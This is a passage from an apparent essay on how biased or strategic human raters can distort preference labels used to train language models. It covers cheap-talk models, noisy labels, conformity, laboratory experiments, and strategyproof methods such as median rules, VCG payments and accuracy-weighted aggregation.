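Crawford and Sobel thought people would settle on the most informative equilibrium. Wolitzky describes a later argument for this by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel, in which an equilibrium fails if a rater who sees no merit in B would want to prove this to the developer if she could. At b = 0.1, her target is 0.1. Babbling fails because it leaves the developer's estimate at 0.5, and she would much rather prove that the merit is 0. The equilibrium with a cutoff of 0.3 passes because it gives her an estimate of 0.15, which is closer to her target than 0. At b = 0.3, babbling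 is the only equilibrium, and it passes. The argument needs further conditions, such as a small chance that the rater is simply honest.

### When random errors make labels believable

Random flips destroy information when the rater is honest but can add information when she is biased. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds communication errors to Crawford and Sobel's model and finds that a small amount of noise can make both sender and receiver better off at almost every level of bias below 1/2.

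The basic idea is credited to the economist Roger Myerson, who in 1991 described a sender with a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. She releases the pigeon in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the listener knows which situation he is in. If it doesn't, he can't tell whether she kept the pigeon or it got lost, so he reacts less strongly to silence. With a reliable pigeon, silence would reveal the other situation, and in Myerson's example no communication would be possible.

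For preference labels, suppose each label flips with a known probability p. The same indifferent rater fixes the cutoff, but the developer now has to allow for flips when it forms its estimates:

estimate after A = [(1 − p)c² + p(1 − c²)] / (2[(1 − p)c + p(1 − c)])

estimate after B = [(1 − p)(1 − c²) + pc²] / (2[(1 − p)(1 − c) + pc])

The table is an illustration calculated from these formulas, and its figures don't come from Blume and colleagues.

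| Labels that flip | Cutoff at b = 0.1 | Error at b = 0.1 | Cutoff at b = 0.3 | Error at b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.031 | None | 0.083 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.032 | 0.03 | 0.078 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.048 | 0.12 | 0.072 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.063 | 0.16 | 0.076 |

At b = 0.3, a perfectly recorded label gives the developer no information, but a label that flips 10% of the time lowers the developer's error to 0.072. Flips help because the developer knows that many of the A labels it receives started out as B, so it estimates 0.285 after A instead of something near zero. A rater who sees no merit in B wants an estimate of 0.3, so she is now willing to choose A.

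The limit on b rises from 1/4 to 1/2 for the same reason. If almost everyone chooses B, nearly every A label is a flipped B, so the estimate after A is close to 0.5. The midpoint between the two estimates is then about 0.5, rather than the 0.25 it would be without flips. A rater who sees no merit in B will therefore choose A as long as b is below 0.5.

At b = 0.1 the flips raise the error from 0.031 to 0.048. They move the cutoff from 0.30 to 0.36, closer to the honest 0.5, which on its own would lower the error to 0.026. But the developer also receives wrong labels and can't tell which they are. Blume and colleagues found that noise can help even at this b if there are more than two labels. In their example, noise affects less than 1% of messages and the error falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

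These gains are small. In this model, noise or a neutral go-between can reduce the error to b(1 − b)/3 at best, a bound that Blume and colleagues take from work by Maria Goltsman and others. At b = 0.3 the bound is 0.070, and the developer can reach it by changing about 13% of B labels to A and leaving A labels alone. An honest rater's labels would give an error of 0.021.

A developer that added noise on purpose would also have to do so without seeing the original labels. If it could tell which labels had flipped, it would treat an unflipped A as a sign that B was almost worthless, and raters would go back to choosing B. Someone else would have to hold the originals, and raters would have to trust that person.

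The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the rater's bias and the flip rate, that flips are equally likely on every pair, and that the developer interprets each label correctly. In practice, raters make more mistakes on close pairs, and a developer that fits a Bradley–Terry model to the labels doesn't correct for bias. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the developer also can't commit in advance to how it will use a label, so the model doesn't describe a developer bound to a fixed training rule.

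### Questions on which the rater is neutral

A rater may be biased on one question but have no reason to lie on another. Wolitzky gives an example from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh. A seller has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller knows what each is worth to the buyer but only wants to make a sale, so the buyer has no reason to believe her praise for either good on its own. But she can credibly say which is better, because she doesn't mind which one he takes. If the value to the buyer of each good, and of keeping his money, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, her advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

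A preference label has the same protection when the rater's bias applies equally to both outputs. Suppose a rater loves poetry and wants models to write more of it. If the developer asks her to score the goldfish poems, she has a reason to give both top marks. If it asks which poem is better, she can't favour poetry, since each choice helps one poem at the other's expense. Because a comparison doesn't show how good either poem is, she can't use it to inflate the scores of both.

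This protection disappears when the outputs differ on the thing she cares about, as the two replies to the hiker do. It may also be fragile when they don't. Wolitzky points out that a sender who is exactly indifferent has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, so a slight private preference could decide her message. For example, a poetry lover who slightly prefers couplets might choose the couplets for that reason alone.

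Consulting several raters is another way to check a biased one. Wolitzky sketches a case with two senders who both know the truth. The listener believes them if they agree and does something they both dislike if they disagree, so neither gains by lying alone. This depends on the senders seeing the same truth, and raters with different tastes do not.

### Raters who want to keep their jobs

Most paid raters probably care more about their next contract than about whether a model recommends mountain guides. That concern affects what they report, especially if a reviewer's approval decides who stays.

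Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that workers can become yes-men even when their employer would rather have their honest opinion. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the basic model. A boss wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can work hard to produce a more accurate estimate. If no further information will ever arrive, the boss can reward hard work only by checking how close the two estimates are. An employee who has some idea of the boss's estimate can then earn more by moving her own towards it.

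Suppose a developer pays a rater for matching a reviewer's choices on pairs of replies, where each reply is equally likely to be the better one. The rater picks the better reply 80% of the time and the reviewer 70%, and their mistakes are independent. If the rater reports her own judgement, she matches the reviewer 62% of the time. Now suppose she has learned from past feedback to guess his choices, for example by noticing that he tends to like formal replies, and her guesses are right 75% of the time.

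| What she reports | Matches the reviewer | Picks the better reply |
|---|---|---|
| Her own judgement | 62% | 80% |
| Her guess about the reviewer | 75% | 60% |

When the rater's own judgement conflicts with her guess about the reviewer's choice, her judgement is right 73% of the time, but there is a 65% chance that the reviewer will disagree with it. She therefore earns more by always following her guess, and she no longer needs to compare the replies carefully. This happens whenever she can guess his choice correctly more than 62% of the time. The developer then pays her for a less accurate copy of the reviewer's opinion, which it already had.

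Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. For a developer, that would mean returning to flat pay, which gives raters an incentive to rush. Hiding the reviewer's opinions would weaken the incentive to conform, but raters also learn the instructions from detailed feedback. Prendergast also expected conformity to push firms towards centralised decisions. Similarly, a developer whose raters report only the reviewer's views could ask the reviewer directly instead.

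Conforming to the reviewer's view may give the developer the answer it wants if raters are standing in for the designers, which is Coyne's extension role. Conformity does harm when the developer wants evidence that the reviewer lacks, such as what people outside the company find offensive.

A rater may conform even if nobody checks individual labels, because she wants to seem competent. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen studied experts with this motive. One of their 2006 results, as summarised in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026), is that experts are generally tempted to tell listeners what the listeners already believe, so there is no equilibrium in which the experts report truthfully.

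For example, suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that B is better than A. Half its raters are skilled and right 90% of the time, and the other half can only guess. If the developer takes labels at face value, it will think a rater who chooses B has a 60% chance of being skilled, and one who chooses A has a 34% chance. The judgement can't be verified, so a rater who honestly chooses A will never be proved right. Every rater who wants to look skilled will therefore choose B, and the developer will learn nothing from the labels.

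An answer key wouldn't necessarily solve this. A rater who doesn't know whether she is skilled, and whose own impression favours A, should still think there is a 63% chance that B is better, so choosing B would give her the better expected reputation even if the truth came out later.

Concern for reputation can also lead people away from the expected answer, as in models that Hörner and Onuchic cite. They also describe a setting in which the pressure to conform disappears for those who know the truth. A judge has to choose between an expert who knows the answer and a quack who knows nothing. She has a little information of her own, which sometimes exposes a false claim. If it exposes neither speaker, she leans towards the one whose claim is more extreme. This offsets the advantage of safe, moderate claims, so the expert does best by telling the truth. If she tossed a coin instead, the incentive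 to say what she expects would return.

Their main application has a human rater as the judge and two chatbots as the speakers. A developer choosing which of two raters to keep would be in a similar position to the judge, and the model suggests that the developer shouldn't automatically favour the rater whose labels look more normal. But the argument assumes that exactly one rater is an expert and that the developer knows enough to catch some false answers, and it may have no such knowledge about the goldfish poems.

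### People tell more truth than the theory predicts

Laboratory experiments support part of Crawford and Sobel's theory. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) paired up participants, mostly UCLA undergraduates. One person in each pair, the sender, saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to the other, the receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned more the closer this choice was to the secret number. The sender earned more the closer it was to the secret number plus d, a bias they both knew. No two people played together more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

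The researchers measured how closely the messages and the final choices followed the secret number. A correlation of 1 means they followed it perfectly, and 0 means they didn't follow it at all.

| Sender's bias d | Messages, predicted | Messages, actual | Choices, predicted | Choices, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
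| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Senders revealed less as their bias grew, as the theory predicts. But except at the smallest bias, they revealed more than they would in even the theory's most informative equilibrium. A bias of 4 corresponds roughly to b = 0.4, where messages should have been uninformative. Yet when senders claimed that the number was 5, it was 1 or 3 in 60% of cases and averaged 3.25. Many were exaggerating, and a receiver who knew this could have learned something from the claim. In one 31-round session, people showed no sign of moving towards the predicted behaviour.

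Receivers didn't benefit from this extra honesty. With a bias of 4, they earned an average of 65.8 points, but could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders earned more than predicted. Receivers trusted the messages too much or corrected for the bias wrongly, so a biased label can do harm even if it contains information. A developer that takes such labels at face value could make the same mistake.

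Cai and Wang sorted about three quarters of participants into types. Some senders always told the truth, while others named the number they wanted the receiver to choose. Some receivers believed everything, and others subtracted the bias from whatever they heard. People may also dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a theoretical paper, starts from this idea and changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that misreporting lowers the sender's utility.

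A few honest raters can make the others more believable too. In the label model with b = 0.3 and no flips, the developer's error falls to 0.072 if a tenth of raters always choose the reply they think is better, about the same as with 10% flips. It falls to 0.046 if half do. The developer knows the proportion of honest raters but not who they are. Honest raters sometimes choose A when the replies are fairly close, so a choice of A no longer implies that B is almost worthless, and biased raters become willing to choose A when B is very poor.

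Language models acting as senders reveal even more. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *Truthful AI Advisors* and found that they revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. The models typically reported the true number plus their bias, which a receiver could easily subtract. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. This result is relevant to preference labelling because a growing share of labels come from models. However, a model that reveals what it knows in a number game may not as readily reveal a preference that it acquired in training and that nobody has measured.

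A sender that learns purely from rewards may never settle on a fixed way of communicating. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a simple learning algorithm with a bias and found that the meanings of its messages kept shifting. The messages stayed more informative than Crawford and Sobel's best equilibrium, but only for a receiver who always knew the algorithm's current habits. A developer that interpreted new labels using a rater's old habits would miss some of that information.

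It is uncertain how far these findings apply to human raters. Students in a laboratory make statements that are plainly true or false, such as "The number I received is 9". But a rater who presses B because she wants bolder models may not feel she is lying, since she does prefer a world in which B wins. An aversion to lying would then protect the developer less than the experiments suggest. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of such experiments, notes that they try to control people's motives with money and leave out many moral and psychological ones. Those may be the motives that matter most to a rater with strong views about AI.

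Different groups of raters have different things at stake. A crowd worker who compares 20 unlabelled pairs for a fixed fee has little reason to steer a model and little hope of succeeding. The documents about Scale AI describe spam, which suggests carelessness rather than an organized effort to steer a model. Raters whose contracts depend on a reviewer have a clear reason to conform. Applicants for InstructGPT's labelling work had a similar reason, because OpenAI screened them for agreement with its researchers. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down choose which replies to rate, and they may end up using the model that results.

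A developer could measure the effect on its own raters by using pairs with planted errors, such as the altered tenancy summaries. It could promise a random half of the raters a small bonus whenever the developer ends up favouring a particular model's replies. If those raters chose that model's faulty summaries more often than the other raters did, the difference would show how much a known stake changes their labels, but not how much a cause they believed in would change them.

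## Training methods that withstand strategic raters

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the developer decides how to interpret a label after seeing it. A developer can instead commit to a training rule in advance, and raters who know the rule can choose their labels with it in mind. The rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever labels the others give.

Suppose three raters each say how cautious a model should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal levels are 2, 5 and 6, and each wants the result as close as possible to her own ideal. If the developer averages honest reports, the result is 4.33. The third rater can report 10 instead of 6, which raises the average to 5.67, much closer to her ideal. If the developer takes the median, the result is 5 whether she reports 6 or 10. She could change it only by reporting less than 5, which would move it further from 6.

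Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe this difference in terms of menus, an idea they take from Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. The other raters' reports leave each rater with a menu of possible results. A rule is strategyproof if an honest report always gets her the result she likes best on that menu. When the others report 2 and 5, the third rater can get any level from 2 to 5 under the median, and an honest 6 gets her the 5. Under averaging, she can get anything from 2.33 to 5.67, but an honest 6 gets her only 4.33.

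A rater who only chooses between two outputs can still exaggerate, even though she can't give an extreme score. If her honest labels on a pair would vary, she can choose the same output every time. She can also misreport her view of one output to help another.

### Lying about one poem to help another

The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule in which each voter ranks the options and gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that developers implicitly use this rule when they pool labels from raters with different preferences and fit one set of scores. An and Du note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that this happens even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

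When a developer compares every pair of outputs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the outputs by their total share of wins, which gives the same ranking as the Borda count. This explains why B wrongly ranks above A in Xing's example of three answers. A won 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, for a total of 120, while B won 40% against A and 88% against C, for a total of 128.

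Under the Borda count, raters can help their favourite by ranking its main rival lower than they honestly would. Suppose five raters compare three goldfish poems. Three of them rank the joke (B) first, the couplets (A) second and a third poem (C) last. The other two prefer A to B but also think C is the worst. These two can help A by pretending that C is better than B.

| | All five honest | Two raters put C above B |
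|---|---|---|
| B's wins against A | 60% | 60% |
| A's wins against C | 100% | 100% |
| B's wins against C | 100% | 60% |
| Total for A | 140 | 140 |
| Total for B | 160 | 120 |
| Total for C | 0 | 40 |

A now has the highest score, although most raters prefer B and said so. The two raters answered honestly when they compared A with B, so checking those labels would not expose them. A gold question that pairs B with C would, because everyone agrees about that pair, but it would be much less useful if honest raters disagreed about it.

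### The damage one rater can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what happens when raters care about the finished model. Each of k raters labels n fixed pairs of outputs. A rater's satisfaction with an output is a weighted sum of its features, such as humour and accuracy, and raters differ only in their weights. Their labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so even an honest rater sometimes chooses the output she likes less. A strategic rater labels as if she had different weights. The developer wants the model that gives raters the highest average satisfaction.

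One method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each rater's weights separately and picks the model with the highest cautious estimate of average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues show with an example that it isn't strategyproof. Suppose Ana cares only about humour and Ben only about rhyme. A balanced poem scores 0.5 on each, and a funny poem scores 0.75 for humour and 0 for rhyme. With honest labels, the balanced poem wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If Ana instead labels as if rhyme annoyed her as much as humour pleased her, the balanced poem seems to give her nothing, so its estimated total drops to 0.5 and the funny poem wins. Ana's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

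A similar lie defeats MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to protect the least satisfied rater. Ana pretends that the balanced poem has no value to her, so she looks like the rater who needs protecting.

The harm can be far greater than the liar's gain. In an example based on the researchers' proof, ten of eleven raters care only about accuracy, and each gets about 1 point from an accurate reply. The eleventh cares only about humour. Reply A is accurate and humourless. Reply B is inaccurate, has slight humour worth 0.01 points to the eleventh rater, and mentions otters, which nobody cares about. If everyone is honest, the developer chooses A, worth about 10 points in total.

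The eleventh rater instead labels as if she cared about otters as intensely as the method allows. In this example, that maximum equals the other ten raters' combined concern for accuracy. The developer estimates that B is worth 9.9995 and A 9.9990, and so chooses B. The eleventh rater gains 0.01 points, but total satisfaction falls from 10 points to 0.01.

This example depends on a feature that nobody cares about, a rater who knows how close the totals will be, and ten others whose preferences are weak by the method's standards. A developer could prevent this manipulation by scaling every rater's weights to the same overall strength, since the eleventh rater would then count for only about a tenth as much as the other ten together. But scaling wouldn't stop Ana, because the funny poem would still win by 0.53 to 0.5 after her false weights shrank to about 0.71 and −0.71.

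### What strategyproof training can cost

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to voting rules that don't use chance. If voters can rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets her favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a strategyproof training method would also give a strategyproof voting rule, so the theorem applies to training too.

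Suppose five raters each have a different favorite reply, worth 1 point to that rater and almost nothing to the others. A sixth reply is everyone's second choice and worth nearly 1 point to each rater. Choosing the sixth would give a total of almost 5. A dictatorship, which always picks one particular rater's favorite, gives about 1. Drawing the dictator by lot doesn't help, because each rater would still pick her own favorite. Randomized rules can also include ones that only choose between two fixed replies, but these do badly when both replies are poor.

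In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves only 1/k of the best possible total. For 100 raters that is 1%, and collecting more labels doesn't improve it. The loss is so severe because the worst case includes an excellent compromise that is nobody's first choice. The bound is a poor guide to how a method performs on a typical dataset.

The median in the opening example is strategyproof even though it isn't a dictatorship. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when raters can have any ranking of the options. In the example, each rater had one ideal level of caution and liked other levels less the further they were from it. In 1980 Hervé Moulin described the strategyproof rules for preferences of this kind, and the median is among them.

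### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a different restriction to avoid the worst case. They assume that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently, so that a model can have any combination of humour, rhyme and accuracy. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps (an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable):

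1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own labels.
2. Calculate a margin of error around each estimate.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, allowing for those margins.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable weights that remain.

If features are independent, the best model maximises every feature whose median weight is positive and minimises the rest. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so exaggerating a weight doesn't give a rater extra votes. Ana also has no reason to vote against rhyme, because removing it wouldn't make room for more humour.

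Real outputs often involve trade-offs that break this assumption. A reply can't be both very short and very detailed, and the answer that recommends a mountain guide can't also be the bold one. The developer must also know which features matter and which labels came from which rater.

With a limited number of labels, the method is only approximately strategyproof. If a rater cares slightly about a feature, an estimation error could give her weight the wrong sign, so she has some reason to exaggerate to make sure her vote counts the right way. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most she can gain is

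κ√(d / n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per rater. The factor κ is large when her pairs reveal little about some of the models that the method could end up choosing. Quadrupling the labels per rater halves the bound.

If everyone is honest, the loss compared with the best possible model has two parts. The first is proportional to √(d/k), where k is the number of raters, so it shrinks as more raters join. The second is proportional to k√(d/n), where n is the number of labels per rater, so it grows with the number of raters unless each supplies more labels. Going from 10 raters to 100 cuts the first part by about two thirds, but keeping the second part constant would take 100 times as many labels per rater, or 1,000 times as many in total. These are upper bounds, so a developer might need fewer labels.

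The first part also depends on the median weight approaching the average weight as raters join, which may not happen if tastes are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters mildly dislike humour, with a weight of −1, and 40% love it, with a weight of 4. The average is 1, so more humour would raise total satisfaction. But the median is −1, so the method would remove the humour however many raters took part.

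### Raters who never waver

Standard training pools all the labels without regard to who gave them, and doesn't estimate anyone's weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this is strategyproof if raters are perfectly decisive, meaning that they always choose the output they prefer.

A rater who wavers between two responses can exaggerate her preference by always choosing the one she favours. Suppose ten raters supply equal numbers of labels for pairs like one of the goldfish comparisons, and nine of them choose B 40% of the time on average. The tenth prefers B by a score gap of 1, so she chooses it 73% of the time when she labels honestly, and B's overall share is 43.3%. If she chooses B every time, the share rises to 46%. A rater who already chose B every time could not raise its share any further, and switching to A would only hurt her.

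The labels of a rater who exaggerates look like those of someone who reads more carefully. In Xing's terms, she has raised her attention multiplier. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that she always does better by exaggerating more, so she has no optimal report. But the room for exaggeration shrinks as preferences become clearer, from 27 percentage points at a preference gap of 1 to 5 points at a gap of 3.

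This result is consistent with that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who assume that raters' choices are noisy, which allows a rater to misreport how strongly she prefers an output. If labels are perfectly decisive, they show only which output she prefers, and in Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting she can't gain by misreporting that.

The two papers also differ in how the developer uses the scores. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' paper, the developer chooses the model with the highest estimated satisfaction. In the other paper, the finished model is given the same mix of pairs as the raters were and chooses between the two outputs with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply.

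This second difference explains why the couplet lovers could gain by lying about poem C, even though they were perfectly decisive. Suppose poem A is worth 2 points to each of them, B is worth 1 and C is worth nothing. If the developer publishes only the top-scoring poem, the lie raises each couplet lover's satisfaction from 1 point to 2. If the model instead keeps choosing between random pairs of the three poems, the lie lowers their average from 1.47 points to 1.33, because the model then sometimes chooses C over B.

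Ordinary RLHF lies between these cases. If a model was equally likely to write either of two outputs before training, a penalty of λ = 1 would make it choose between them with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. A weaker penalty makes it choose the higher-scoring output more often. The guarantee may therefore fail in practice, even with decisive raters.

When it does hold, and each rater supplies the same share of labels on every kind of pair, standard training is equivalent to answering each question as a randomly chosen rater would. This ignores how strongly people feel, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way.

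They looked for such losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model replies. In all four, the strategyproof rule lost only a limited part of the achievable satisfaction, and it lost less where majorities were larger. The data on replies came from 2,387 people. Some of them would have been worse off under the strategyproof rule than if the model had chosen at random, and this was also true under standard training and under the rule that maximised total satisfaction. These calculations use preferences estimated from choices people had already made, so they measure how much satisfaction the rule loses, not whether anyone would try to manipulate it.

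### Charging for influence

Another way to discourage exaggeration is to make it expensive. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share one model, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores possible outputs. The developer trains the language model to maximise the groups' total satisfaction, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

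The reward models have a fixed scale, so a group can't multiply all its scores by ten. But Sun and colleagues prove that, without charges, a group that sees some value in every output can always gain by understating the value of the one it likes least. They find that lying usually benefits a group in other cases too.

Their remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which economists developed for auctions and public projects. Each group pays for the loss that its participation causes the others. Suppose one hospital would gain $4,000 from a terse model, and the others would together gain $5,000 from a chatty one. If the first hospital claims a gain of $8,000, it gets the terse model but pays $5,000, so it ends up $1,000 worse off. If its gain really is $8,000, it pays the same $5,000 and comes out $3,000 ahead, and claiming $20,000 instead would not change the model or the payment.

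The developer can calculate these charges from the reports alone, so the method can work for judgements that no later event can confirm, such as a hospital's preference for terse answers. However, it requires groups that can put a price on their preferences and are willing to pay. That may be realistic for business customers who commission a model together. Crowd workers expect to be paid for their opinions and are unlikely to accept a charge for influencing a model they may never use.

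Calculating the charges exactly also takes one extra training run for each group, to find out what the developer would have built without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can use models saved partway through the main run, which needs no extra training but weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may produce negative charges.

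They tested the idea on Llama-2 7B, an open language model, with two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless replies and the other wanted humour. In the other test, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness to the source. Without payments, a group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating how far its preferences differed from the other group's. When groups had to pay for their influence, a group did best by reporting honestly in every case. The researchers chose from a limited set of blended models instead of retraining for each report, and they tried only these two kinds of lie.

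### Rewarding a record of accuracy

A developer can also pay raters in influence, by giving more weight to those who have been right before. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, propose this for services such as navigation apps. Workers compare two statements about current traffic, one saying that a route is congested and one saying that it is clear. Each reports a probability that the first is right, and the platform trains its model on the weighted average. Road sensors later show which statement was correct, and the platform updates each worker's weight:

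new weight = old weight × (1 − α × squared error)

The step size α controls how quickly weights fall. The squared error is the squared difference between the worker's report and the outcome, which is 1 if the road she was asked about was congested and 0 if it was clear.

If a worker thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion, her expected squared error is 0.24 when she reports 60% and 0.28 when she reports 80%, so she can expect to keep more of her weight by reporting honestly. A cruder formula could reward exaggeration. If the platform gave full weight for absolute errors of up to 0.2, half weight for errors of up to 0.5, and none beyond that, the same worker would expect a weight of 0.3 if she reported 60% and 0.6 if she reported 80%.

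Hao and Duan also prove that methods that estimate accuracy without an answer key, such as Dawid and Skene's, aren't strategyproof in this setting. Workers can make themselves look reliable by siding with the majority.

Their own scheme learns whom to trust, but its guarantee is weak in the short run. They prove that, over T rounds with N workers, its average squared error exceeds the best worker's by at most 3√(ln N / 2T). With 50 workers and weekly updates for two years, the limit on this excess is 0.41, while always answering 50% would give a total error of only 0.25. The limit falls below 0.05 only after about 7,000 rounds. Actual performance may be much better.

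The larger obstacle for preference labels is that no sensor can later verify them, for example by measuring which of two goldfish poems is better. Hao and Duan say that general crowdsourcing sites lack this kind of verification. Gold questions, which have known answers, are a poor substitute because a rater who wants to steer the model can answer them correctly and still misreport preferences elsewhere.

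The scheme also assumes that raters want influence for its own sake. A rater with an agenda might report honestly on traffic for months, then use the weight she has gained to promote the one answer she cares about.

### How common steering is

None of these papers measures how often raters try to steer a model. Hao and Duan cite studies in which a substantial number of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers lied on screening questions, for example about their experience or the devices they owned, to get better-paid tasks. This doesn't show that they would also misreport their judgements of replies to change a model.

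Paid raters usually have little power to steer training. The average crowd worker on MultiPref supplied about 0.4% of its labels. Workers didn't choose which pairs they saw, and they probably didn't know how their answers would be used in training. To use the lie about poem C, a worker would have had to know that A and B were close and to receive a pair that included C.

For such a workforce, a developer may do better with methods that tolerate a small share of bad labels, whatever their cause. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several that assume somebody has corrupted a fixed fraction of the data. These methods try to limit the damage without removing the reason to lie, so they can also help when raters are careless.

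People who vote on public comparison sites, by contrast, know that their votes affect a ranking. They can write their own prompts, and some may work for a company whose model is being ranked. Organised groups have manipulated online polls and product reviews for years, and researchers have shown, mainly in simulations, that coordinated votes could change the rankings of language models.

Interest groups could have the most effect on narrow topics, which receive fewer ratings. Twenty campaigners would make no difference among a million thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on all subjects. But if a product received only 100 ratings on advice about winter mountain routes, the same 20 people would supply a fifth of them. In the goldfish example, a determined fifth of raters cut B's majority from 73% to 58%.

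Raters may have the strongest incentive to label strategically on a small panel whose decisions bind the developer, such as the representative body that Coyne recommends for political controversies. Each member would have a reason to care about the result, and would know how her label counted if the developer published its rule for combining votes, as a fair process would probably require.
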